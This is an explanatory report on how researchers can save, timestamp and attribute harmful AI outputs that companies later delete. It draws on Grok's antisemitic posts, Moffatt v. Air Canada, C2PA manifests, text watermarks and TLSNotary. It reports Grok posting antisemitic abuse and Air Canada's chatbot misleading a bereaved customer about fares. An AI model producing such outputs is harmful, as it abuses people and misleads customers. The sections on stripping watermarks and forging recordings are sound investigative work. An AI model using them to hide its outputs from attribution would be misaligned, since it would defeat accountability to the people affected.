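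The researchers chose this format to comply with X's rules and to respect people's "right to be forgotten". The second reason is weaker when the deleted words are a company's own. The format also means that the usable dataset shrinks over time, so two teams that fetch the text in different months will analyse different posts, and neither can fully check the original results.

A researcher could still use the leftover IDs to request every Grok post in the dataset from 8 July 2025 and compare the share that has vanished with the share for other days. A high share would show that Grok posts from that day disappeared after the team collected them, but not what the posts said.

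Many of the worst posts may never have entered the dataset. Migliarini and colleagues warn of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain after others have been removed. Their crawler searched for existing Grok replies, then worked up each thread to the posts that had prompted them. If Grok's reply was already gone, the crawler usually missed the whole thread. About 89.7% of the threads it collected were complete, but that figure mostly reflects whether the posts above Grok's reply were still available.

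The toxicity results show how misleading this can be. The team ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for several kinds of abuse. It flagged 366 replies, about 0.09% of the total, but none as an "identity attack", meaning abuse of people for traits such as religion or ethnicity. Yet Grok had posted antisemitic abuse for a day during the period studied. Deletion is an obvious explanation, but at least three features of the study could have produced the zero even if nothing had been deleted.

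One is the size of the sample. In most months the crawler took up to 300 conversations from each six-hour window, but in July it took only about 150 while the team tested new settings. The sixteen hours that xAI blamed on faulty instructions fall within three windows, assuming that these began at midnight UTC, so the dataset has roughly 450 conversations from them. Grok's traffic was far heavier. *Fact-check?* cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, which is more than 6,000 a day for one kind of request in one language. Suppose that Grok took part in 10,000 conversations in a window and that 100 of them contained an antisemitic reply. A random sample of 150 would include

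$$150 \times \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1.5$$

of them on average, even if xAI had deleted nothing.

The labelling could also hide identity attacks. For replies with an overall toxicity score above 0.9, the software checked for severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks, in that order, and assigned the first label that fitted. An antisemitic insult could therefore be counted only as an insult. The published totals fit this reading. The 117 toxic, 150 obscene, 63 insulting and 36 sexually explicit replies add up to exactly 366, so each reply has one label. A zero for identity attacks means only that no reply reached the last check and was labelled an identity attack.

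The high threshold probably excluded coded abuse as well. "Every damn time" contains no slur or threat, and a program that reads only Grok's reply may find little wrong with it. The team's reviewers examined only the 366 flagged replies, so they would not have caught what the program missed.

The paper's account of the collection omits how soon after each window the crawler ran. The team may have saved posts that xAI later removed if the crawler ran within minutes, but could not have if it ran weeks later. If the team still has the July text, searching it for the phrases that reporters quoted would help show whether those posts were saved.

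Two other 2026 studies of Grok also lost material between collection and analysis. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) searched X minute by minute for Grok's replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025. They collected 452,045 posts and ended up with 169,137 complete question-and-answer pairs. The difference isn't a deletion rate, because they also dropped threads that Grok had started and replies by other bots, and they don't report how many pairs they lost for each reason. It's also unclear whether the 452,045 posts are only Grok's replies or include the surrounding posts.

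*Fact-check?* accounts for missing replies more fully. The researchers recovered Grok's reply for 75.3% of 47,899 queries. Of the other 11,846, they marked 4,657 as having no reply, 3,655 as never looked up and 3,533 as ambiguous, and left one unmarked. The 4,657 with no recorded reply, just under 10% of all queries, may include both deleted replies and questions that Grok never answered.

The study also reports how many of the questioned posts were missing, so readers can estimate how much their absence affects the results. Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on 19,042 of the posts in the final sample, which excludes deleted posts, and called 51.4% of them true. People may be quicker to delete false posts, which would make this share too high. If the 4,495 missing posts had received verdicts at the same rate as the others, about 65%, and every verdict had been "false", the share called true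 would fall to about 45%. That would still support the finding that many of the questioned posts were accurate. Nobody can make the same estimate for toxic replies in @GrokSet, because only X and xAI could know how many Grok posts disappeared before the crawler reached them.

### The first hour

The best-prepared people start saving posts before anything goes wrong. Nelson describes how a compromising tweet by Congressman Anthony Weiner survived because an opponent was already following and archiving his account. By contrast, Richard Grenell deleted more than 800 tweets in 2012 after he joined a presidential campaign, and Nelson thought most of them no longer existed outside Twitter's own archives and those it shared with the Library of Congress. Anyone who studies a public bot can follow and archive its account in the same way, with a recorder installed and a separate account ready.

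Suppose such a bot on X has just posted an antisemitic reply. The plan below starts with whatever will disappear soonest. It is not suitable for sexual images of children, which are illegal to save in many countries.

1. **Minutes 0 to 5.** Start the recorder and open the bot's reply at its own address. Scroll up through the question to the first post, and open every picture and quoted post on the way. Take an uncropped screenshot as well, in case the recording fails.
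2. **Minutes 5 to 10.** Submit the reply, the question and the first post separately to Save Page Now and to a second archive such as Perma.cc. Open each result in a logged-out window to make sure that it isn't a login page or an error. Copies in several independent archives are much harder to manipulate than a screenshot, as *The Use of Web Archives in Disinformation Research* (2023) points out.
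3. **Minutes 10 to 25.** Find out how widespread the problem is. Scroll slowly through the bot's recent replies with the recorder running, and save an unbroken run that includes the harmless ones. A researcher who saves only the offensive posts can't later say what share of the bot's output they made up. Put the addresses in a spreadsheet and set Auto Archiver to work on them.
4. **Minutes 25 to 35.** Save the context: the system prompt and its edit history if the company publishes them, any page that names the current model, the company's statements and the first news reports.
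5. **Minutes 35 to 45.** Stop recording, disconnect from the internet and replay the file. If the viewer has been quietly fetching missing items from the live web, they will now fail to appear. Reconnect and record them again while they still exist.
6. **Minutes 45 to 55.** Hash every file. Write down who made each one, when, in which time zone and from which account, and note every capture that failed. Give a copy of the files to a colleague and send the hashes to someone outside the team.
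7. **Minutes 55 to 60.** Reload the original addresses with the recorder on. If the reply was visible at 14:05 and missing at 14:58, the two recordings place its disappearance within 53 minutes. Repeat the check through the day, since the company may remove posts in batches.

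## How can a saved copy be shown to be unaltered?

In February 2026, English Wikipedia editors found that the operator of archive.today had altered some archived pages. Zannettou and colleagues had studied captures from this on-demand service, also known as archive.is. Wikipedia had more than 695,000 links to it on around 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*.

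The alterations came out of a feud between the archive's anonymous operator and the blogger Jani Patokallio, who had written in 2023 about who might be behind the site. In January 2026 the operator added a script to the site's CAPTCHA page, which checks that visitors are human. The script made visitors' browsers flood Patokallio's blog with requests. On 7 February Wikipedia's editors began to discuss whether to keep linking to the archive. Mitchsavl reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (2026), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, that the main argument for keeping the links was that many sources survived nowhere else. On 18 February evidence emerged that the operator had replaced a name in some archived pages with Patokallio's. Two days later the editors decided to remove the links.

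Nothing on the altered pages would have warned a reader. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* (2026) reports that one was a third party's blog post that Patokallio had discussed in his own article. Editors could therefore compare it with an earlier quotation. Patokallio says in Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday* (2026) that the operator soon undid the changes. The pages should therefore now show the original text, and the best remaining evidence of tampering is a set of archived copies of the altered pages, which a Wikipedia editor had linked to in the discussion.

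It's unclear how much doubt this casts on the rest of the archive. In the comments under his article, Mitchsavl asked how anyone could trust such an operator not to alter large parts of the archive with an automated tool. Another editor later objected that they had heard of only one case of tampering, and that its circumstances were unusual. Mitchsavl replied by citing earlier misconduct, such as an unapproved bot that had added the archive's links to Wikipedia, but he cited no other altered pages. There is no sign of wider tampering, but nobody outside the archive can rule it out for pages that survive only on archive.today. If a deleted AI output survives only there, the copy is still a useful lead, but the AI's developer could reasonably refuse to accept it as proof.

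### Checking a page that an archive rebuilds

An obvious safeguard is to hash an archived page soon after capture and again before relying on it. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017), in *Difficulties of Timestamping Archived Web Pages*, tried this on "Michael's Evil Wayback", a private archive they had set up for such demonstrations. On 17 July 2017 they saved a NASA page about atmospheric carbon dioxide. In August the saved page gave the latest measurement as 406.31 parts per million. They changed the number in September, and in October the same address, with the same capture date, showed 270.31. The hash of the page's code had also changed, so comparing it with the August hash would have revealed the alteration.

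They also tried altering a graph. The graph was a separate image file, so the page's code stayed the same, its hash stayed the same, and the check missed the change. The solution was to hash every file that makes up the page and then hash the list of hashes:

$$h = H\big(H(\text{code}) \,\|\, H(\text{image}_1) \,\|\, H(\text{image}_2) \,\|\, \dots\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the results end to end. A change to any one file changes $h$.

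Comparing hashes works only if every file comes back identical each time, which is unusual on real archives. The Wayback Machine, for example, shows visitors a replay of the stored WARC file, with links rewritten and a banner added. For *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023), Aturban, Klein and colleagues used the same 16,627 pages from 17 archives as in the group's work on archives that changed address. They replayed each page 39 times over about 14 months (442 days according to the abstract, 422 by the dates in the method section). Only 1,920 pages, or 11.55%, gave the same combined hash every time, while 2,670 gave a new one at every replay. About 40% had already changed by the second replay.

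The researchers left out banners and rewritten text to be fair to the archives, but they counted the address and capture date of every embedded file, so an identical picture from a different capture registered as a change. The share of pages whose words or pictures changed must therefore be lower than the reported 88.45%. Not all the changes were trivial, though, because pages from the Internet Archive still produced many new versions when the researchers compared only the contents of files. Stability didn't indicate quality either, since 587 of the 1,920 unchanging pages came from one archive that saves almost no scripts and replays pages poorly.

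The changes had several ordinary causes:

- Some pages contain scripts that behave differently on each visit. One page's script chose its header picture at random from three.
- An archive may fill gaps later. One image was missing on 17 November 2017 and present the next day, because the researchers' own request had prompted the Internet Archive to fetch it from the live web.
- If an archive can't serve the exact copy, it may redirect the visitor to the nearest one in time. In December 2017 a request for a capture from August 2008 led to one from November 2009, with different content.
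- One archive used a service that disguises email addresses to prevent spam, so every page with an email address came out differently each time.
- Servers fail, and archives upgrade their software. After one such upgrade the Wayback Machine could again replay CNN front pages that had been failing for about four years.

Gap-filling could mislead someone studying a deleted AI output. Suppose a bot posts a generated image, and a crawler saves the page but misses the image. The company then puts a blurred version at the same address. When someone first opens the capture, the archive may fetch the blurred version and show it under the page's original date. A careful reader would check the image's own capture date, which can differ from the date in the banner.

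Outsiders can also exploit these weaknesses. Some scripts build new links when an archived page is replayed. If the archive fails to redirect those links to its own copies, the browser loads part of the page from the live web, and whoever controls that live server can change what readers see. Aturban and colleagues report this from earlier security research, and add that the Internet Archive has since restricted where its pages can load material from but has not eliminated the problem. If the page came from the website of the company under investigation, that company may control the live server.

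A changed hash is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The researchers concluded that, across a large archive, ordinary changes can be impossible to tell apart from malicious ones.

### Making a copy that others can check

Hashing the stored file avoids the replay problem. A WARC or WACZ file is a fixed string of bytes, so an unaltered copy gives the same hash every time. But the researcher needs to have the file, and large public archives generally don't let visitors download theirs, so in practice the researcher has to hash a recording made in their own browser.

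The hash also has to be stored where the holder of the file can't change it. The Internet Archive publishes hashes of its WARC files, but an intruder who could alter the archived pages might also alter the hashes. Similarly, a researcher who keeps a recording and its hash on the same laptop could replace both.

A **trusted timestamp** is proof from an outside party that a file with a given hash existed by a given time. The usual method follows RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The researcher's software sends the hash, but not the file, to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns them in a token. Anyone with the file, the token and the authority's certificate can check the timestamp later, even if the researcher has died or the authority has closed. They have to trust that the authority's clock was right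 and that nobody had stolen its signing key. Certificates also expire, so anyone keeping evidence for decades should have the file and token timestamped again before then.

OpenTimestamps, a free service, relies on Bitcoin's public ledger instead of a single authority. It combines many users' hashes into one hash and puts it in a Bitcoin transaction. Each user keeps a small proof file that connects their hash to the transaction. Thousands of computers hold copies of the ledger, and rewriting an old entry would take more computing power than the rest of the network has. The time is much less exact, though, because the proof may take hours to complete and the people who add blocks to the ledger set each block's time themselves, within limits that allow errors of an hour or two.

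Both methods need a file or a hash, so a researcher can't just submit the web address of a bot's post, as Aturban and colleagues noted of the blockchain services in 2017. Someone has to save the page first, and the timestamp covers whatever that person saved.

Webrecorder's signing specification allows two kinds of digital signature on a WACZ file. The ArchiveWeb.page extension can sign with a key it creates in the user's browser. This signature shows that nobody without the key has changed the file, but it doesn't identify the signer, and a forger could create a key just as easily. An organisation that runs its own recording server can sign with a certificate for its web domain and attach an RFC 3161 timestamp. A reader then knows, for example, that a particular university's server made the recording by a particular time. How much the reader can trust that signature depends on the university's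 reputation and the security of its server.

**Hashes in several archives.** *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) proposes using web archives to check each other. Its program fetches an archived page and writes a short "manifest" file containing the page's address, its capture date, two kinds of hash and the exact commands that produced the hashes. The program publishes the manifest at a web address that includes the manifest's own hash, then asks several archives to save it. To hide a later change to the archived page, someone would also have to alter the manifest in all the other archives.

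They tested the method on 1,000 pages from the Internet Archive and saved three manifests for each page in each of four archives, making 12,000 archived manifests. One of the archives, WebCite, flagged their computer as suspicious after 100 requests, and another, Perma.cc, had to raise its free limit of ten pages a month. The test hashed only each page's main code, so it would have missed the altered carbon dioxide graph. A third archive was archive.is, whose operator was caught altering pages seven years after the test. That would not defeat the method, because a single dishonest archive can't change the copies in the others, but it shows why the archives must be really independent. The researchers warn against counting Archive-It and the Internet Archive separately, because the Internet Archive runs Archive-It.

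Later work by the same group describes all such schemes as proofs of concept that few people have adopted. A researcher can still do a simple version manually by posting the hashes of the day's recordings on a public page and asking two archives to save that page.

The remaining safeguard is parallel capture, in which several people or archives separately save the same page while it is still up. This depends more on speed and luck than on technology. The copies are independent only if each came from the original site. If one archive saved its copy from another, the two will match even when both are wrong.

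A dispute over the old blog of Joy-Ann Reid, an American television host, shows why such precautions matter. In December 2017 she apologised for "insensitive" posts about gay people on the blog. In April 2018 she claimed that someone had fabricated content on the blog, in the Internet Archive's copies of it, or in both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues remark that the Archive's case would have been stronger if an independent service could have confirmed that the archived pages had not changed. Such a service could not have shown whether someone had broken into the live blog before the Archive saved it.

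### A worked example

Suppose a bot on X posts an abusive reply. A researcher records the page at 10:00, and at 10:05 an RFC 3161 authority timestamps the hash of the recording. The company that runs the bot deletes the reply at 10:40, and a year later it says the bot never posted those words.

The researcher hashes the file again and gets the same hash as the one in the token. This proves that the file existed by 10:05 and has not changed since. The researcher therefore cannot have made the recording after the deletion or copied it from the news reports published at noon.

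The timestamp does not prove that X's server sent the page. Anyone with some technical skill can edit a WARC file. At 9:50 a forger could have recorded a real, harmless reply by the same bot, replaced the text with something abusive and recalculated the hashes inside the file. If they sent the new file's hash to the authority at 10:05, they would get an equally valid token, because the authority receives only the hash and cannot check the file's contents. The secure connection between browser and website does not help either. It protects the page on its way to the browser, but both ends share the keys, so the saved traffic contains nothing that only X could have produced.

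The 10:00 start time is no better established than the content, because it comes from the researcher's own computer, whose clock they can set to any time.

Now suppose a colleague in another city submitted the reply's address to Save Page Now at 10:20. The Internet Archive's own computers then requested the page from X. If that capture shows the same words, the forger would also have needed to tamper with the Internet Archive or get help from someone there.

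| Claim | Timestamped recording alone | With the Internet Archive's capture at 10:20 |
|---|---|---|
| The recording existed by 10:05 | Proved | Proved |
| Nobody has changed it since | Proved | Proved |
| The researcher made it at 10:00 | Rests on their word | Rests on their word |
| X's server sent these words | Rests on their word | Strong evidence |
| The reply was still public at 10:20 | No evidence | Strong evidence |
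| The company deleted it at 10:40 | No evidence | No evidence |
| The AI wrote it, and not an employee | No evidence | No evidence |

Further recordings from just before and just after 10:40 would show when the reply disappeared, but not who removed it.

The timestamp also makes later evidence more valuable. If a newspaper publishes another person's screenshot at noon with the same wording, the researcher can't have copied it, because their own file already existed at 10:05. The match supports only the words that appear in both, since a forger who had seen the real reply could have kept most of it and made one sentence more damaging.

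OpenTimestamps would work less well here. If the transaction entered a block stamped 10:30, the true time could easily be after 10:40, so the proof would not by itself show that the file existed before the deletion. It would still protect against a forgery made the next day. A researcher can use both services on the same hash at almost no extra cost.

### Custody

Investigators also keep a chain of custody, a log of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. The most widely used guide for online material is the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020. It is for people who gather evidence of war crimes and human rights abuses, but its steps also suit deleted AI outputs. The protocol has no legal force of its own.

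The protocol shares many steps with the plan for the first hour, such as saving the surrounding context, hashing each file and noting who made it, when and from which account. It also asks investigators to keep the page's source code and the metadata of any embedded media. They then set the original file aside, analyze only a copy and log every transfer. For the recording in the example, an entry might read: "11:30 UTC, A. gave B. a copy on an encrypted drive; B. recalculated the hash and it matched."

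Once a timestamping authority has a file's hash, gaps in the rest of the log do less harm. If B. loses track of the drive for a month and the file still matches the hash, nobody changed the file in that month. The log matters most for the five minutes between the recording and the timestamp, when no outside party could have noticed a change. For those five minutes, a second person in the room or a video of the screen is better evidence than careful log entries made later. Having the file timestamped within seconds is simpler still.

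### What US courts require

American federal courts require little proof that a record is authentic before letting a jury see it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that offers an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from the person who took a screenshot is often enough. The other side can still argue that the screenshot is fake, and the jury decides whom to believe.

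Two provisions added in 2017 allow a written certificate to replace a live witness in showing that a saved copy is unaltered. Both require advance notice so that the other side can object.

- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generated, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces accurate results. A researcher could use it for a browser recording by having an expert certify how the recording software works.
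- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies a "process of digital identification". In practice this usually means that the copy and the original have the same hash.

The hash in a Rule 902(14) certificate shows only that the copy in court matches the researcher's original, so the 9:50 forgery would pass too. The official committee note to Rule 902(13) gives an example close to the problem of attribution. A certificate may establish that a printout of a web page is authentic, but the defendant may still argue that they did not put the statement on the page. An AI company could likewise accept that a post appeared on its bot's account but deny that the bot wrote it.

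Courts have differed over copies from the Wayback Machine, mostly about who has to explain them. In *Telewizja Polska v. Echostar* (2004), a federal court in Illinois accepted archived pages with an affidavit from an Internet Archive employee. In *St. Luke's Cataract & Laser Institute v. Sanderson* (2006), a Florida court refused archived pages because they had no such affidavit. A federal appeals court approved the use of archived pages in *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), where the Internet Archive's office manager had testified about how the archive works and compared the exhibits with the archive's own copies. Some trial courts have accepted archived pages without a witness, treating the archive's accuracy as beyond reasonable dispute, but another appeals court rejected that approach in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022).

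A researcher who expects a lawsuit should plan to ask the Internet Archive for an affidavit. The archive's standard form has long included a warning that the date of a capture applies to the page's code and not necessarily to its images. For a bot that generates images, that exception could cover all the evidence.

### Proposed rules on AI evidence

The federal judiciary has been considering two new rules on evidence and AI. They deal with different problems, and neither is in force.

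Proposed Rule 707 is about whether an AI system's conclusions are reliable. It would apply when someone offers an AI's output without an expert witness and that output would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, such as a face-recognition match presented by someone who only ran the software. The offering party would have to show that the system used sound methods and enough data. The judiciary published a draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule for now and prepared a new version, which would normally require an expert and would give the other side notice. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains why in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

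Rule 707 would probably not govern most records of AI failures. Someone who offers a chatbot's dangerous medical advice in court is trying to prove that the chatbot gave the advice, not that the advice is correct. The rule would be more likely to apply if a company used a deepfake detector's output to challenge a researcher's screenshot without calling an expert to explain that output.

Draft Rule 901(c) addresses evidence that AI may have fabricated. At present, both sides argue over authenticity under Rule 901's low standard. Under the draft, a party objecting to an item would have to make an initial showing that AI had fabricated it. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic, as the law firm Baker Botts (2026) explains. Timestamps and parallel captures would become more valuable, because a researcher could no longer rely on testimony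 that was merely believable.

The draft rule may miss the most common way to fake a chatbot's answer, which is to change the words on a web page in a browser and take a screenshot. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the committee preferred to limit the rule to items fabricated with generative AI, which this method doesn't use. In 2025 the committee decided to hold the draft in reserve so it could be used quickly if fakes became a problem in court.

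Neither rule will take effect soon. In June 2026, the committee's parent body sent Rule 707 and the question of deepfakes back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version of Rule 707 more than three years away at the earliest. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the two rules are needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. For now, a researcher should prepare evidence for Rules 901 and 902 as they stand.

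### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Smaller disputes may need far less proof that a copy is unaltered. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the same site that gave the actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied after travelling and was turned down.

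Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which was enough evidence to win the case. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected its argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or about 812 dollars with interest and fees.

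Moffatt's screenshot had no timestamp from an outside party, no hash and no signature, but it didn't need them because Air Canada didn't claim that the screenshot was fake. When Moffatt sent it to the airline in February 2023, an employee replied that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Neither side suggested that a human had typed the answer. The tribunal can also accept evidence that a court would exclude. If Air Canada had denied the conversation, Moffatt's only evidence would have been an image that anyone could have made in a browser. The tribunal would then have had to decide whether to believe Moffatt or the airline, or ask for the airline's logs.

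## Can an output be tied to the AI system said to have produced it?

If Air Canada had disputed that its chatbot wrote the words in Moffatt's screenshot, Moffatt would have needed evidence linking them to the chatbot. A timestamp would not have been enough, because the screenshot could have been faked before it was timestamped. Evidence of that link can come from a mark that the AI company put into the output, an outside party who took part in the connection, or a new run of the same system.

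### Signed metadata

The usual mark on an AI image is a signed note inside the file. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and companies call the notes Content Credentials. According to the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, each note is a "manifest" made of assertions, a claim and a signature. For an image from ChatGPT, the process runs roughly like this:

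1. The software writes the assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which tool made it. One of them is a hash of the image, known as a "hard binding", which ties the manifest to this image and no other.
2. It hashes each assertion and lists the hashes in the claim.
3. It signs the claim with OpenAI's secret key and may add a trusted timestamp, so that people can still check the signature after the signing certificate expires.
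4. It stores the manifest in the image file.

A checking program follows the same chain. It finds the claim, checks the signature and timestamp, and looks up whether the signer's certificate has been revoked. Then it compares the assertions with their hashes, does the same for any earlier files that went into the image, and finally hashes the image itself.

Suppose someone takes a harmless ChatGPT image and paints in something offensive. The signature is still valid, but the image no longer matches its hash. If they correct the hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If they correct the claim too, they need OpenAI's key to sign it. They could sign with their own key, but the checker would show a different signer or no trusted signer.

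A company would find it hard to disown an intact manifest, because it would have to argue that someone had stolen its key or tricked its software. But the manifest proves only that the company's tool handled the file. OpenAI warns that its marks don't show how much of the content its tools generated, so a real photograph that ChatGPT only retouched may carry one too. The marks also don't record the prompt or the user, so a researcher can't tell from them whether someone asked for the harmful content or the system added it unprompted.

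OpenAI attaches manifests to images from ChatGPT and its API, and to PDFs that its tools export. Claude adds them to supported files such as PNGs and JPEGs, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Meta also adds them to images. OpenAI and Anthropic offer free public checkers for these files. An ordinary chat answer or an agent's deletion of a database has no manifest because neither is a file.

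Manifests are also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes. The copies that circulate in a scandal have usually gone through several of these, so the person who generated the image may be the only one with an intact manifest. A researcher should ask for the original file, preferably in a zip archive so that messaging apps don't recompress it, and run the checker before opening it in an editor.

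A missing manifest doesn't show where an image came from. The image may have come from a camera or from a model that never attaches manifests, or it may be a screenshot of a ChatGPT image. OpenAI also doesn't attach manifests to API images from models it is about to retire, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. When OpenAI's own checker finds no mark, the result is inconclusive. A company therefore can't rebut an accusation by pointing out that an image lacks its credentials.

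### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the output itself, so it can outlast the metadata. OpenAI also puts SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, into its images and audio. OpenAI says the watermark can survive light cropping or a screenshot, but heavy cropping or compression may destroy it.

Text watermarks work because a language model often has several good candidates for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally decides between the candidates, but the watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. Anyone with the key can later check whether a passage fits the pattern. OpenAI's method, textGrain, prepares several adjusted sets of word probabilities that average out to the model's own. The key selects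 a set, and the model uses those probabilities to pick a word at random.

The arithmetic of detection is easiest to follow in a simpler scheme. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) describes it and attributes it to Anthropic, though Anthropic's own account differs. A key sorts the possible next words into green and red, and the model slightly favours green. Suppose that the split is even, so that unmarked text is 50% green on average, and that marked text is 60% green. In a passage of $n$ words, the marked text exceeds the chance level by this many standard deviations:

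$$z = \frac{0.6n - 0.5n}{\sqrt{n \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = 0.2\sqrt{n}$$

With 100 words, $z$ is 2, a score that unmarked text would reach by chance about 3% of the time. With 400 words, $z$ is 4, which unmarked text would reach by chance less than once in 20,000 passages.

OpenAI's published results show the same dependence on length. It set its detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked passages. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (words or word pieces) and about 95% of those of 400. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, because it leaves less choice of words. Detection also varied across the 24 official EU languages, from 69.0% for Spanish to 42.2% for Romanian, in a test done before OpenAI strengthened the mark in languages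 where detection was weaker.

At 200 tokens, a match is strong evidence that a watermarked OpenAI model wrote the psychology passage, because a match is about 80 times as likely if one did as if none did (80% against 1%). Failure to find the mark is weaker evidence that the passage was unmarked, since failure is about five times as likely with unmarked text (99% against 20%). After someone changes a quarter of the words, the detector finds the mark only 17% of the time. Failure is then almost as likely with marked text as with unmarked text (83% against 99%), so it is very weak evidence. Translation or thorough paraphrasing can also remove the signal.

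The 1% false-alarm rate matters most to researchers who test in bulk, because 1,000 human-written passages would produce about ten false matches. InfoQ adds that repetitive code and configuration files can trigger false alarms under the green-and-red scheme.

Text watermarks have an advantage over C2PA because they are in the wording itself and so survive screenshots. A researcher can type out the answer from an image and test it, as long as the transcription is exact and the image contains enough text. Most of the Grok posts from July 2025 would have been too short. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content doesn't require watermarks on outputs under 200 tokens, about 150 English words, or on snippets of code.

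A researcher could get around the short length of individual posts by pooling them. Three hundred replies of 40 tokens each make 12,000 tokens, which should be enough to show whether an account's posts generally come from a particular company's models. Pooling would help with a forum like Moltbook, where people could post as agents. It would not show which individual posts a person wrote, and the owner could still have told the agent to write a marked post.

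A genuine watermark can also accompany a misleading record. Anthropic says that its mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and a translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. The mark contains nothing about the user or the conversation, so a staged answer passes the test as easily as a spontaneous one. Someone can also change a few words of a marked answer, such as the dose of a drug, and leave most of the pattern intact. Researchers have shown that, with some watermark designs, a person who collects enough marked text can sometimes learn to forge the pattern without the key.

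### Access to the detectors

The EU's AI Act is the main reason these marks have spread. Since 2 August 2026 it has required companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Search Engine Journal lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not xAI, as signatories to the part of the code of practice that covers marking by AI providers. It also reports that OpenAI dropped an earlier watermarking plan in 2024, after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less.

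The two companies that have published the most detail differ in where they mark text and in who may look for the mark:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where text carries a watermark | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; elsewhere, only for API customers who switch it on | Supported models worldwide |
| Who can check a file's credentials | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who can apply to check text | Research and academic institutions that study text provenance or detection | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some others |

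A harmful ChatGPT answer to someone in Chicago would therefore normally have no watermark. Someone investigating an answer in Paris may not qualify for OpenAI's text detector, because the programme is for people who study the technology itself. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, was "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

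The company under suspicion also has a conflict of interest. It holds the key and runs the detector, so nobody else can verify a negative result. A researcher with access can reduce this problem by submitting the disputed passage in an unlabelled batch with known Claude outputs of similar length and some human writing. If the detector flags the known outputs but not the disputed passage, the negative result is more credible. This won't work if the passage is already famous, since the company could recognise it.

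Investigators can't rely on watermarks to identify output from open models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run the model with the watermark switched off.

### Notarised web sessions

HTTPS, the secure connection behind the padlock in a browser, confirms to the user which website they are connected to, but a saved session can't prove to others what the site sent. At the start of the connection, the server uses a digital signature to show that it is, say, the chatbot company's server. That signature covers only the set-up, not the pages or answers that follow. The server and the browser then agree on a set of secret keys for the session, and both use them to attach a check code to every message they send.

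Only the browser and the server have the keys used to compute the check codes, so the browser can use the codes to verify that a message came from the server. A third party can't rely on them, because the browser's user could have forged a message with the same keys. If a chatbot wrote "take one tablet", the user could change this to "take ten tablets" and compute a valid code for the new message. A third party who received the altered session and its keys would find that all the codes were valid.

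TLSNotary is a protocol that fixes this by bringing in a third party, the notary, while the session is under way (TLS is the encryption layer of HTTPS). *VET Your Agent* (2025), which applies the idea to AI agents, sets out four steps:

1. The user's software opens a connection to the company's server with the notary's help.
2. The user and the notary run the user's side of the encryption jointly. They use multi-party computation, a technique by which two computers calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. Neither can complete the session alone, so the user can't forge the server's messages, and the notary can't read the conversation.
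3. When the session ends, the notary signs a short code that fixes the transcript without revealing it.
4. The user shows all or part of the transcript to whoever wants to check it. That person compares it with the notary's signature and uses the server's certificate to confirm which site sent it.

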